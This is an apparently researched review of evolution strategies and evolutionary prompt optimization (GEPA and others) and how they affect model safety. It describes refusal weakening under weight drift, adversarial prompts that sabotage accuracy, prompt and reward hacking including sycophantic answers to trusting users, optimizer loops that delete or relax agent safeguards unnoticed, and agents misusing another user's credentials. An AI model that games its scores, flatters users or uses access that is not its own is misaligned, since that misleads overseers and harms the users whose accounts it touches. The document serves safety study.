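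These levels are close to the distances that ES covers. The drift of 0.002 after 500 rounds lies between the strict and the loose limits for safety. Qiu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model for 1,000 rounds in the conciseness experiment. The predicted drift over that many rounds is 0.0029 per weight at the lower of the two noise settings in the table and 0.0043 at the higher one. Random noise of 0.0043 per weight would have lowered the model's coding score by between a sixth and two-fifths. The experiment did not test coding, so it is unknown whether ES lowered the score too.

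Testing a model with random noise added to its weights is still a poor substitute for testing an ES model, because the small nonrandom part of the ES weight change may be what matters. Chen and colleagues found that the effect of a weight change depends strongly on its direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B by gradient descent on harmful examples for ten steps, then moved the weights along the resulting direction. Safety collapsed quickly while the other scores held up. When they searched for the worst direction, even the smallest step they plotted destroyed every ability. An ES run whose score rewards compliance, even indirectly, adds a directed push of this kind to the random walk.

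Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers every direction. If a model averages a safety score of p under noise of size σ, then after its weights have moved a total distance D, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score drops below 50% once D exceeds 0.0038. GRPO moved Qwen3-4B by about 1 and ES moved it by 87, so for changes of that size the formula promises practically nothing with either method. Chen and colleagues describe the guarantee as loose, and it has to be, since it allows for the worst direction.

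Qiu and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for the idea that training under noise makes a model sturdier, and the work does give that idea some support. Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of a small, 127-million-parameter model at every step of pre-training. The model's basin became wider, and it lost less ability in later fine-tuning. But they averaged the loss over general web text, so the noise protected a broad range of abilities. ES averages only the task score, so widening the basin for Countdown does not necessarily widen it for refusal.

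### Noise in the activations

Some models become more harmful under noise before they become incoherent. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, left the weights unchanged and added random noise to the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The share of harmful replies rose by up to 27%, and the increase was statistically significant in most of the models they tested.

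Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. As the noise grew, it went straight from coherent refusals to nonsense or silence, without giving harmful answers in between. Shahani and Scheutz suggest this is because its developers rewarded harmlessness during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with how the model behaved under noise, because its safety basin was as wide as its basin for basic ability. The two studies agree less about Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues found that its safety basin was also as wide as its basin for basic ability, but noise made it more harmful in the activation experiment.

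The exception matters because much of the research on ES uses Qwen2.5 models. If their refusals are unusually resistant to random disturbance, an ES run could leave refusal intact in Qwen2.5 but weaken it in another model.

The 27% figure isn't an estimate of what ES would do, because activation noise is drawn afresh every time the model runs, while ES leaves one fixed change in the weights, shaped by selection. Shahani and Scheutz also selected noise levels for changing the scores significantly while keeping the text readable. They judged replies with Llama Guard 2, which they warn may label incoherent text as harmful, though they checked outputs by hand to limit this.

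Their claim that deeper safety training gives no extra protection is weaker still. It rests on versions of Gemma 2B that were trained on school mathematics for different lengths of time and all scored similarly under heavy noise, but these versions did not differ in safety training.

### What is known about refusal after ES

No published study appears to have measured refusal before and after fine-tuning all of a language model's weights with ES. Work that uses the word "alignment" doesn't necessarily fill this gap, because raising a reward aligns a model only if the reward captures the behaviour in question. For example, Hoy and colleagues cite the 2025 method ESSA ("Evolutionary Strategies for Scalable Alignment") as evidence about efficiency, namely that ES becomes practical at scale when it searches a small, low-rank set of parameters.

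Searching fewer parameters could still help with safety, because the total distance covered by the random walk grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters searched. At the same α, T and N, searching four million parameters instead of four billion would shorten that distance by a factor of about 32. This comparison is rough, because a step in one low-rank parameter can change thousands of weights at once, and low-rank methods may use larger steps.

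The evidence so far suggests that ES is at least as likely as GRPO to change refusal by accident, but it gives no reliable estimate of the size of the change. GRPO did little damage to general knowledge in these experiments, but the earlier results on gradient fine-tuning show that small, targeted changes can also remove refusals. Hoy and colleagues found that moving the weights the same distance damaged general abilities more in GRPO's direction than in the ES direction. GRPO did less harm because it moved the weights much less.

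A direct and fairly simple experiment would compare the original model with an ES model, a GRPO model of equal task accuracy, and a copy of the original with random noise of the same total size as the ES change. If refusals fell as much in the noisy copy as in the ES model, random drift would explain the loss, and fewer rounds or more perturbed copies per round should fix it. If refusals fell only in the ES model, the task score must have favoured compliance, and a shorter run would reduce the loss without removing its cause.

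In that case, the remedy is to include refusal in the fitness score. A Countdown run already generates 30 × 200 × 500 = 3 million answers, and adding 50 harmful requests to the 200 training problems would increase that total by a quarter. ES could then correct weight changes along directions that affect refusal. Because ES averages over noisy copies of the model, it would also favour refusals that survive small changes to the weights, which would be useful if someone later fine-tuned the model again.

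## GEPA and the evolution of prompts

A developer who can reach a model only through a paid online service can't add noise to its weights or merge it with another model, but can still change its prompt. The hard part of evolving prompts is producing useful variants, because replacing a few words at random usually turns a sentence into nonsense, whereas a weight is still usable after a little noise is added.

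### Letting a language model write the variants

Researchers solved this problem by having a language model mutate and recombine the prompts. Given the prompts "Decide whether the review is positive or negative" and "Read the text carefully and label its sentiment", a model can write "Read the review carefully and decide whether its sentiment is positive or negative", which is a crossover of the two and still a sensible instruction. To mutate a single prompt, the model rewords it.

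*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to carry out two classical evolutionary algorithms on prompts. In the genetic version, GPT-3.5 combines two parent prompts and rewords the result, and the better half of the old and new prompts survives. The other version imitates differential evolution, which builds a new list of numbers from three old ones as a + F·(b − c), where F is a scaling factor. GPT-3.5 finds the passages in which two prompts differ, rewrites them, and works them into the best prompt so far. It leaves shared passages unchanged because they have probably helped both prompts survive. On a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the differential version raised the accuracy of the small model Alpaca-7B from 50% with a hand-written prompt to 76%, compared with 70% when GPT-3.5 rewrote everything. On 22 harder reasoning tasks, GPT-3.5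 itself gained 3.5 points on average.

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, also evolved the instructions for mutating. If P is a task prompt, M is an instruction for changing it and + joins two texts, then

P′ = LLM(M + P) and M′ = LLM(H + M)

where H is a fixed request to improve the instruction M. Each of 50 units in the population carries its own M. Pairs of units compete on 100 training questions, and a mutated copy of the winner replaces the loser. After 20 to 30 generations, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with 80.2% for an earlier method that used a single fixed mutation instruction. The winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION".

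### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

In both systems, the score shows which prompts did well but not why. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model that writes the variants a record of what went wrong. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, works on systems that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each step, or module. A question-answering system might have one module that writes search queries and another that summarizes the documents found. A candidate is one complete set of module prompts, and a rollout is one run of the system on one example, including the scoring.

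GEPA divides the training data into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a Pareto set, on which it compares candidates. It then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of rollouts:

1. **Choose.** Pick a candidate from those that do best on at least one example in the Pareto set.
2. **Run.** Try it on three random examples from the feedback set. Record each module's inputs, reasoning and outputs, along with the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler error or a list of documents the search missed.
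3. **Reflect.** Pick one module, taking them in turn. Show a language model the module's prompt and the records, and have it work out what caused the failures and write a new prompt.
4. **Test.** Run the changed system on the same three examples. Discard it if its score is no higher, and otherwise add it to the pool and score it on the whole Pareto set.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the Pareto set. This comparison matters because three examples are a weak test. If the old and new prompts each solve any given example half the time, the new one beats the old by chance in about 34% of trials.

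GEPA can change a prompt substantially. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia articles, the module that writes the second search query started with a one-line prompt naming its inputs and output. The evolved prompt explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question asks about, so the second query should look for what is missing. For example, it says that if the first summary contains the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the second query should search for the region. GEPA always instructs the reflecting model to write down such task-specific facts, because the system may not have them later.

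### Choosing among three prompts on four tasks

Always improving the prompt with the best average can leave a search stuck on one approach. GEPA therefore looks at each task separately. Suppose three candidates have these scores:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

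A and B tie for best on tasks 1 and 3, A is best on task 2, and C is best on task 4. A dominates B, meaning it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one, so GEPA removes B from the selection. A then leads on three tasks and C on one. GEPA picks the next prompt to improve with probability proportional to these counts, which is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for C.

C remains a candidate even though it has the lowest average of the three. It may contain an instruction that solves task 4, and a later rewrite could build on that instruction. M2N2's shared reward protects models with rare skills for the same reason.

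This rule accounts for about half of GEPA's gain. On four benchmarks with the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points. Without this rule, the gain was 6.1 points when GEPA always worked from the best candidate, and 5.1 when it worked from the best four.

GEPA also has an optional crossover step. If one descendant of a system has a better query prompt and another has a better summary prompt, the step builds a system with both. Crossover raised the average score for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to using the same settings for both models.

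### GEPA against reinforcement learning and other optimizers

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks: HotpotQA, IFBench (following exact instructions about the output), HoVer (finding the evidence for a claim), PUPA (protecting private information) and two sets of mathematics problems. GRPO, the gradient-based method from the comparisons with ES, used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark. MIPROv2 is an earlier prompt optimizer that searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples.

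| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B: start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA rollouts | GPT-4.1 mini: start | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
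| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and by six points on average, though its lead on LiveBench-Math is too small to mean much. Its largest leads were 19.0 points on HotpotQA and 13.7 on HoVer. On both, GEPA's written feedback lists the documents that the search still has to find, whereas GRPO learns only from the score. GRPO did better on AIME, probably because competition mathematics depends more on skills in the weights than on missing instructions.

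Agrawal and colleagues report in the abstract that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That ratio counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to reach its best IFBench prompt, but the whole run took 3,593. Over complete runs, GRPO used between 3.4 and 13 times as many rollouts as GEPA. Agrawal and colleagues also note that recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Since GRPO hardly improved HotpotQA scores and slightly lowered IFBench scores, the results show that GEPA learns more from a few thousand rollouts, but they show little about how much GRPO could improve with longer training. GRPO trained small add-on matrices, and training all the weights in a check on HoVer gave a similar gap.

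On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA gained 12.2 points on average, compared with 5.6 for MIPROv2 and 6.1 for TextGrad, which uses a language model's written criticism in place of a gradient. All the methods had similar budgets, and the GEPA runs on this model cost $86 in total.

GEPA uses most of its rollouts to score candidates on the Pareto set, and it needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to find its best prompts. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tries to use the rollout budget more efficiently by predicting how well prompts will do in validation and using the predictions to decide which ones to explore.

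### Comparisons published in 2026

GEPA's advantage over other prompt optimizers is smaller in some later tests. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) compared optimizers on nine reasoning tasks with GPT-4o, averaging ten runs of each. The paper's own method shows a language model the outputs of two prompts, asks which are better and why, and has the losing prompt rewritten. Among the optimizers, this method came first on four tasks, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two.

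Other results depend on the starting prompt. In *SePO*, Tao, Wu and Wong (2026) found that TextGrad averaged 70.4% over five benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3.2, below the 71.9% of a hand-written prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Their own method reached 76.4%, but they did not test GEPA. Their method evolves the prompt of the model that writes the prompts, using the same search that it later applies to the task. Promptbreeder stops one level short of this because its request H never changes. *RLPE* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompts.

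*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8% after 445 scored runs, while manual prompt engineering added a statistically insignificant two percentage points. Part of GEPA's gain came from answer format. For example, the evolved prompt asks for exact values instead of decimals. The result comes from a single GEPA optimization run, so it does not show how much the gain would vary between runs.

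A prompt can also score higher by gaming the test. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking, the counterpart of reward hacking in a model's weights. On a set of instruction-following tasks, a language-model judge flagged prompt hacking in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. Singhal and colleagues did not run GEPA on these tasks.

### Reading a prompt and moving it to another model

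An evolved prompt is much easier to inspect and edit than evolved weights. A developer can compare two versions line by line, delete one bad instruction and keep the rest. After an evolution strategies (ES) run, nearly every weight has changed slightly, and no single change corresponds to an instruction.

Reading a prompt does not reliably reveal its effect. Nothing about the word "SOLUTION" explains why it worked so well for PaLM 2-L. More worryingly, Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it searched for distracting additions that make a model fail, while keeping the task and all the necessary information intact. One evolved prompt added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which a reviewer would probably have found odd but harmless. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from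 the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer.

Prompts are also more portable than changes to weights, which usually transfer only between models that share a base model. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had evolved for Qwen3 8B, its average score rose by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the gain from evolving prompts for it directly. A 27.7-point rise on HotpotQA accounted for about half of the average gain, while scores on IFBench and the two mathematics sets rose by between 1 and 3.5 points.

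In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts carried over less well to other models. GEPA's prompts helped most on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model they were evolved for, raising its algebra score from 91.7% to 100% and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 88.9% to 94.4%. Hand-written prompts beat the evolved ones on both benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on algebra with GLM 5. The reported scores are all multiples of 1/36, so the differences may be only a few questions.

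The two results are compatible if an evolved prompt contains two kinds of advice. Information about the task, such as what a second search should look for, is useful to almost any model, but corrections for one model's habits may be useless or harmful to another. A prompt's safety can also depend on the model. *Masked Erosion* (2026) reports a GEPA-evolved prompt that caused no harm with the model used in the search but was followed by a few harmful runs with another. A developer who changes the underlying model therefore has to test the prompt again, even if its text is the same.

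### Prompts and principles evolved for safety

None of GEPA's six benchmarks tests whether a system declines harmful requests, but one of them, PUPA, includes a safety goal in its score. In PUPA, a trusted model rewrites a user's request before sending it to a more powerful outside model, and uses the reply to answer the user. The score combines answer quality with how much personal information leaked, and the written feedback includes both parts. GEPA raised the score from 80.8 to 91.9 with Qwen3 8B and from 78.6 to 94.5 with GPT-4.1 mini. The combined score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer leaks and how much from better answers.

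Two other projects evolved prompts for narrower safety tasks. Fernando and colleagues used Promptbreeder to evolve two long prompts that recognized hate speech with 89% accuracy, compared with 80% for a one-line hand-written prompt. *SecureForge* (2026) searches for coding requests that often lead language models to write code with security flaws, then optimizes prompts to reduce those flaws. GEPA reduced flaws significantly more than MIPRO did. The evaluation also counts programs that pass their tests and contain no known type of flaw, so a prompt can't do well on that measure by making the model write harmless code that doesn't work.

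Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved written principles for a group of models. Six agents, all running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, live on a six-by-six grid for 40 turns. They gather wood, stone and gems for two team projects, and can also talk, steal or attack. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates the agent that has contributed least, which gives each agent a reason to harm its rivals. The fitness of a set of principles, or constitution, is

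S = max(0, 0.5·P + 0.3·V − 0.2·C)

where P is the share of the projects completed, V is the share of agents that survive and C is the frequency of aggressive acts. Three populations of ten constitutions evolved over 30 rounds, with the best fifth of each moving to its neighbours every five rounds. The table gives averages over ten simulations.

| Principles | Projects completed, % | Survival, % | Conflict, % | Fitness S |
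|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard, put yourself first | 26 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest (human-written) | 30 | 33 | 0 | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus, told the goal | 51 | 33 | 9 | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91 | 33 | 0 | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution replaces general values with concrete priorities, above all to deposit resources as soon as an agent has any. Agents following it spent 0.9% of their actions on communication, compared with 62.2% under the human-written principles. Kumar and colleagues present the result as a 123% improvement in social stability. The human-written principles had already eliminated conflict, and the simulation removes four of the six agents whatever they do, so all of the improvement over those principles comes from productivity.

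The experiment shows that a search can roughly triple productivity without bringing conflict back, as long as conflict lowers the fitness score. But the score's weights would also allow a bad trade, because completing another 40% of the projects adds 0.2 to the score, which would fully offset a rise in conflict from none to the maximum.

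## How evolved prompts lose their safeguards

AI agents, systems in which a language model acts through software such as email or a database, often have safety rules in their prompts. An optimizer can rewrite or delete these rules like any other text. GEPA, from Agrawal and colleagues, keeps a new prompt only if it outscores the old one on a few tasks. A test that decides which changes to keep is called an acceptance gate. If several safety rules prevent the same harm, a gate is unlikely to detect the loss of one, because the others still prevent it.

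Hau-Sing So, Daixian Liu and Weicai Long call the gradual loss of such overlapping rules "masked erosion". In *Masked Erosion* (October 2026), they ran hundreds of small improvement loops to find which gates allow it. The loops change only the harness around the model.

### Four safeguards against one mistake

Most of the AppWorld experiments use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. AppWorld is a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent runs errands for a user. The agent's notes contain logins for several apps. In some tasks, called trap tasks, the note for the app it needs holds another user's working login. Nobody is attacking the agent. In *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), which introduced this scenario, the notes come from the agent's own sessions with different people. The agent can always look up the right login, so it never needs the wrong one. An automatic audit counts a run as harmful if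 the agent uses the other person's access for anything beyond logging in, or changes that person's account.

The starting harness has four safeguards:

- AUTH labels each note with its owner's name.
- VERIFY allows a noted login only if it matches the user's own.
- PROFILE requires a check, after logging in, that the account belongs to the user.
- CAUTION forbids using other people's logins or acting on their accounts.

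So and colleagues measured the harm rate for all 16 combinations. The table gives half of them.

| Safeguards present | Harmful runs on trap tasks, % |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.0 |
| AUTH only | 0.0 |
| VERIFY, PROFILE and CAUTION | 0.8 |
| VERIFY only | 0.8 |
| PROFILE and CAUTION | 5.8 |
| CAUTION only | 16.7 |
| PROFILE only | 41.7 |
| None | 69.2 |

They call a set of safeguards protected if its harm rate is at most 5%. A deletion is masked if the set is protected both before and after it. The margin of a protected set T is the smallest number of deletions that would leave it unprotected:

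m(T) = min |T \ T′| over all subsets T′ of T with h(T′) > 0.05

where h(T′) is the harm rate with only the safeguards in T′, and |T \ T′| is the number of safeguards deleted.

The full set has a margin of 2 because it stays protected after any single deletion but not after losing both AUTH and VERIFY. The remaining pair's 5.8% is so close to the threshold that the true margin could be 3. VERIFY alone has a margin of 1. The harm rates of the full set and VERIFY alone differ by less than one percentage point, so measuring harm hardly distinguishes a harness with three spare safeguards from one with none.

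A gate that checks for harm has the same problem. After a masked deletion, new harm can't exceed 5% of trap-task runs, since that is the limit for all harm. A typical batch in these experiments has 40 tasks, about four of them traps, so the chance of seeing any new harm is at most 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. At the 1.6% rate of new harm that So and colleagues measured, the chance is only about 6%.

### One loop, step by step

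In most of the experiments, which So and colleagues call stress loops, the proposed change in each generation is to delete one randomly chosen safeguard, and the gate accepts or rejects the deletion. In the loop below, the gate accepted a deletion if the new harness solved more of the 40 tasks than the old one and caused no new harm on any trap task in the batch. The harm rates come from 40 later runs on tasks that the gate never used.

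| Generation | Proposed deletion | Decision | Safeguards left | Margin | Harm with DeepSeek, % | Harm with Qwen3-30B, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | all four | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | PROFILE | accepted | AUTH, VERIFY, CAUTION | 2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | AUTH | accepted | VERIFY, CAUTION | 1 | 0.0 | 35.0 |
| 3 | CAUTION | accepted | VERIFY | 1 | 2.5 | 57.5 |
| 4 to 8 | VERIFY, each time | rejected | VERIFY | 1 | 2.5 | 57.5 |

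The gate rejected all five attempts to delete VERIFY, the last safeguard, and the final harness was still safe with DeepSeek, the model used in the loop. With the same harness, the weaker Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 23 of 40 runs. Qwen3-30B had lost most of its protection in the second generation, when the loop deleted AUTH, a safeguard DeepSeek could do without.

### Drift and selection

A deletion that causes no visible harm passes or fails on task success. Let g be the average gain in success from the deletion, n the number of tasks in the batch, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two harnesses on a single task. The strength of the signal is

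z = g·√n / σ

A greedy gate accepts the new harness whenever it solves more tasks. A paired gate also requires the lead to be statistically significant. It ignores tasks on which both harnesses succeed or both fail, and calculates how often coin tosses would give the new one at least as large a lead on the rest. Suppose the results differ on eight tasks. If the new harness wins seven of them, chance would do at least as well 3.5% of the time, and the gate accepts it. If it wins six, chance would do at least as well 14.5% of the time, and the gate rejects it.

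The chances of acceptance are roughly

P(greedy) ≈ Φ(z) and P(paired) ≈ Φ(z − z_α)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z_α is 1.645 for a 5% significance level. The next table applies these formulas to an invented case with σ = 0.5.

| True gain from the deletion | Tasks in batch | z | Greedy gate accepts, % | Paired gate accepts, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | any | 0 | 50 | 5 |
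| 10 points | 20 | 0.89 | 81 | 23 |
| 10 points | 40 | 1.26 | 90 | 35 |
| 10 points | 120 | 2.19 | 99 | 71 |

With z near zero, the deletion neither helps nor hurts, and noise decides. So and colleagues call this drift, a term they borrow from population genetics. A greedy gate is very prone to it. When they compared harnesses with identical copies of themselves, the greedy rule accepted the copy as an improvement 40% of the time, and the paired rule did so 1.3% of the time. (The greedy figure is below 50% because some comparisons end in a tie.)

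When z is large, deleting the safeguard actually helps the agent finish its tasks, perhaps because the safeguard required an extra step. Selection then favors the deletion, and a significance test won't prevent it because the gain is real.

### Which gates kept the harness protected

So and colleagues ran 411 loops under ten gate rules, 96 in AppWorld and 315 in OpsSim, a simulated operations service. All but 18 were stress loops, and most ran for eight generations.

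In AppWorld with DeepSeek, every deletion had a z between about −1.1 and 1.1, so most of the outcomes were due to drift. Greedy gates accepted 48% of proposed deletions and left five of six harnesses unprotected, four of them with no safeguards. Paired gates accepted 4% and left none of their six unprotected. The final harnesses from greedy gates solved 35.8% of new ordinary tasks, compared with 40.0% for the starting harness, so the accepted deletions did not help.

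However, the paired gate accepts a real improvement of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. It also allows a small new chance of drift in every generation. A projection by So and colleagues gives a paired AppWorld loop a 19% chance of ending up unprotected after 64 generations and a 77% chance after 200.

In OpsSim, loops lost protection more often when safeguards kept the agent from solving ordinary tasks. The agent has to clear out-of-date entries from a system, and in trap tasks the notes include a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. One safeguard, CONFIRM, requires the agent to ask the owner first. With a limit of three steps per task, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and every task with none. Under the paired gate, 7 of 12 loops then lost protection. With a limit of four steps, the safeguards did not reduce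 the share of ordinary tasks solved, and 2 of 12 loops lost protection.

To control how much CONFIRM reduced task completion, So and colleagues kept the four-step limit and made the owner fail to reply on some tasks, so an agent waiting for permission could not finish them. The table shows how many paired-gate loops, out of six, ended unprotected.

| Success lost because of CONFIRM, points | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks per batch | 120 tasks per batch |
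|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 8.3 | – | 1 | 5 |
| 15.0 | 0 | 6 | – |

Larger batches made the harness less safe, as the formula predicts. A larger batch makes it easier to detect that the agent works faster without CONFIRM, and a gate that scores only success doesn't penalize removing it. The result for 120 tasks is less precise than it looks, because those batches repeated tasks from a smaller pool. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten accepted deletions. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem.

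### Why measuring harm is not enough

Adding a safety test to the gate prevents the worst outcomes but doesn't keep the spare safeguards. The table covers five gates in AppWorld, with six loops each. The batch audit is the gate from the loop above, and the large audit checks each new harness with 120 extra runs on trap tasks. The ablation gate is a remedy described below.

| Gate | Unprotected loops | Mean final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B, % | Ordinary tasks solved, % |
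|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48 | 36 |
| Greedy with batch audit | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40 | 41 |
| Greedy with large audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21 | 44 |
| Greedy with one-layer ablations | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4 | 37 |
| Paired | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4 | 39 |

With the large audit, all six harnesses were safe under DeepSeek, but five had a margin of only 1. In a version of OpsSim where each kind of trap had exactly one safeguard, the same audit rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy rule would have accepted, because each deletion immediately caused measurable harm.

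Including harm in the fitness score recovered much of the lost safety in Hammoud and colleagues' merges, but it has the same limit, because the penalty can only count harm that occurs in the batch. When So and colleagues rescored the recorded AppWorld decisions, subtracting five times the harm rate from each score, the gate would have accepted 19% of the deletions that left a harness unprotected, down from 42%. It would still have accepted 56% of the masked deletions, compared with 57% without the penalty.

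Losing spare safeguards matters if a company later moves the harness to another model, because safeguards that are interchangeable for one model may not be for another, as was the case with DeepSeek and Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs with final harnesses that kept AUTH and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 runs with those that kept AUTH alone, and in 89 of 200 runs with those that lacked AUTH.

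This comparison somewhat exaggerates the practical danger, because Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, and few companies would switch to a model that fails so often. Two other models that So and colleagues tried, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, can do the tasks. With these models, among harnesses that were still protected when run with DeepSeek, those from the less cautious gates misused credentials only 2.5 percentage points more often than those from paired gates.

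### What optimizers change on their own

Planted deletions test the gate but not the optimizer, which might never propose them. In the other 18 loops, DeepSeek was asked to make the harness cheaper to run and rewrote it freely. It rarely deleted an entire safeguard and usually relaxed the check inside it. One rewrite of PROFILE required the account check only when the owner of a note was unclear, so the agent skipped the check unless it already suspected a problem. When PROFILE was the only safeguard, the original version allowed harm in 38% of runs and the rewrite in 63%. Gates accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by 7.5 points on average, so noise alone does not explain why they were selected.

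So and colleagues also ran GEPA three times on the AppWorld harness, without modifying its code. They let it edit four pieces of text: a header for the notes, the template for each note, the credential rules and an initially empty list of task tips. The score measured only task success.

One run returned the starting harness unchanged. The other two kept the credential rules word for word but turned the note template into an instruction to log in. In one of these two, each stored login included the sentence "Use these exact credentials to authenticate to {app} as {owner} whenever needed". That run also added about 3,000 characters of tips, mostly for saving steps. GEPA's prompts often grow this way. In *Beyond the Answer*, the final prompts were about twice as long as the initial ones.

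None of the three final harnesses caused harm with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, the two that GEPA had rewritten misused credentials in 2 of 40 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the starting harness. Both rewritten harnesses therefore became less safe with the weaker model, although their safety rules were intact. The rules overrode the new template with DeepSeek, but not always with Qwen3-30B.

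So and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The seven harmful runs came from four tasks, and even for the worse harness the difference is not significant when tasks are counted instead of runs. The changes also brought no clear benefit, since the two rewritten harnesses solved 35% and 45% of new ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the original.

A language model that checked whether each safeguard was still present rated all four as intact in both harmful harnesses. It also flagged 17 of GEPA's 45 rewrites of the credential rules as weakening a safeguard. When So and colleagues read these 17, they found that 13 made the rule stricter and only two relaxed it. GEPA had kept neither of those two. Using this model as a filter would have blocked mostly stricter rules and missed the harmful change.

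A human reader might have noticed the template, because the new instruction is in plain English. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues argue for reading evolved prompts. They ran GEPA with scores that were deliberately easy to exploit. One score rewarded the model for agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users while correcting those of sceptical users, and an evolved prompt explained how to recognize each type of user and what to tell them. Prompts that caused frequent reward hacking usually described it explicitly, and did so more consistently than the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Deleting the passages that described hacking generally reduced it and kept the useful advice, although leftover phrases sometimes still encouraged hacking.

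This method has a gap that also affected the GEPA harnesses. Just as a prompt need not contain a rule that its current model follows anyway, an evolved prompt need not mention reward hacking if the model already does it without instructions, so reading the prompt would not reveal the hacking. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) that corrupted feedback can also steer a prompt optimizer towards unsafe instructions.

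### Frozen safety text and one-layer ablations

The simplest remedy is to stop the optimizer from changing the safety text. In four of the loops that allowed free rewriting, So and colleagues restored the original safety text before each test. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of new ordinary tasks on average, the most of any group, and misused credentials in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. In the three-step version of OpsSim, they froze only CONFIRM, and all six loops stayed protected, though success was five points lower than with the greedy gate.

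Freezing requires a developer to know which text matters for safety. In one of the four AppWorld harnesses, a tip added outside the frozen text discouraged extra account checks. Freezing the credential rules would not have helped with GEPA either, since GEPA left them unchanged and altered the template.

The other remedy measures the margin more directly. Before accepting an edit to safety text, the gate removes each remaining safeguard in turn and tests the others on 30 trap tasks. It rejects the edit if removing any one safeguard leads to harm in more than 5% of runs.

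In the loop above, this gate would probably have stopped the second deletion. Once PROFILE is gone, removing any one of AUTH, VERIFY and CAUTION still leaves a protected pair, so the gate allows the deletion of AUTH. Removing VERIFY next would leave only CAUTION, which has a harm rate of 16.7%, so the gate rejects that edit.

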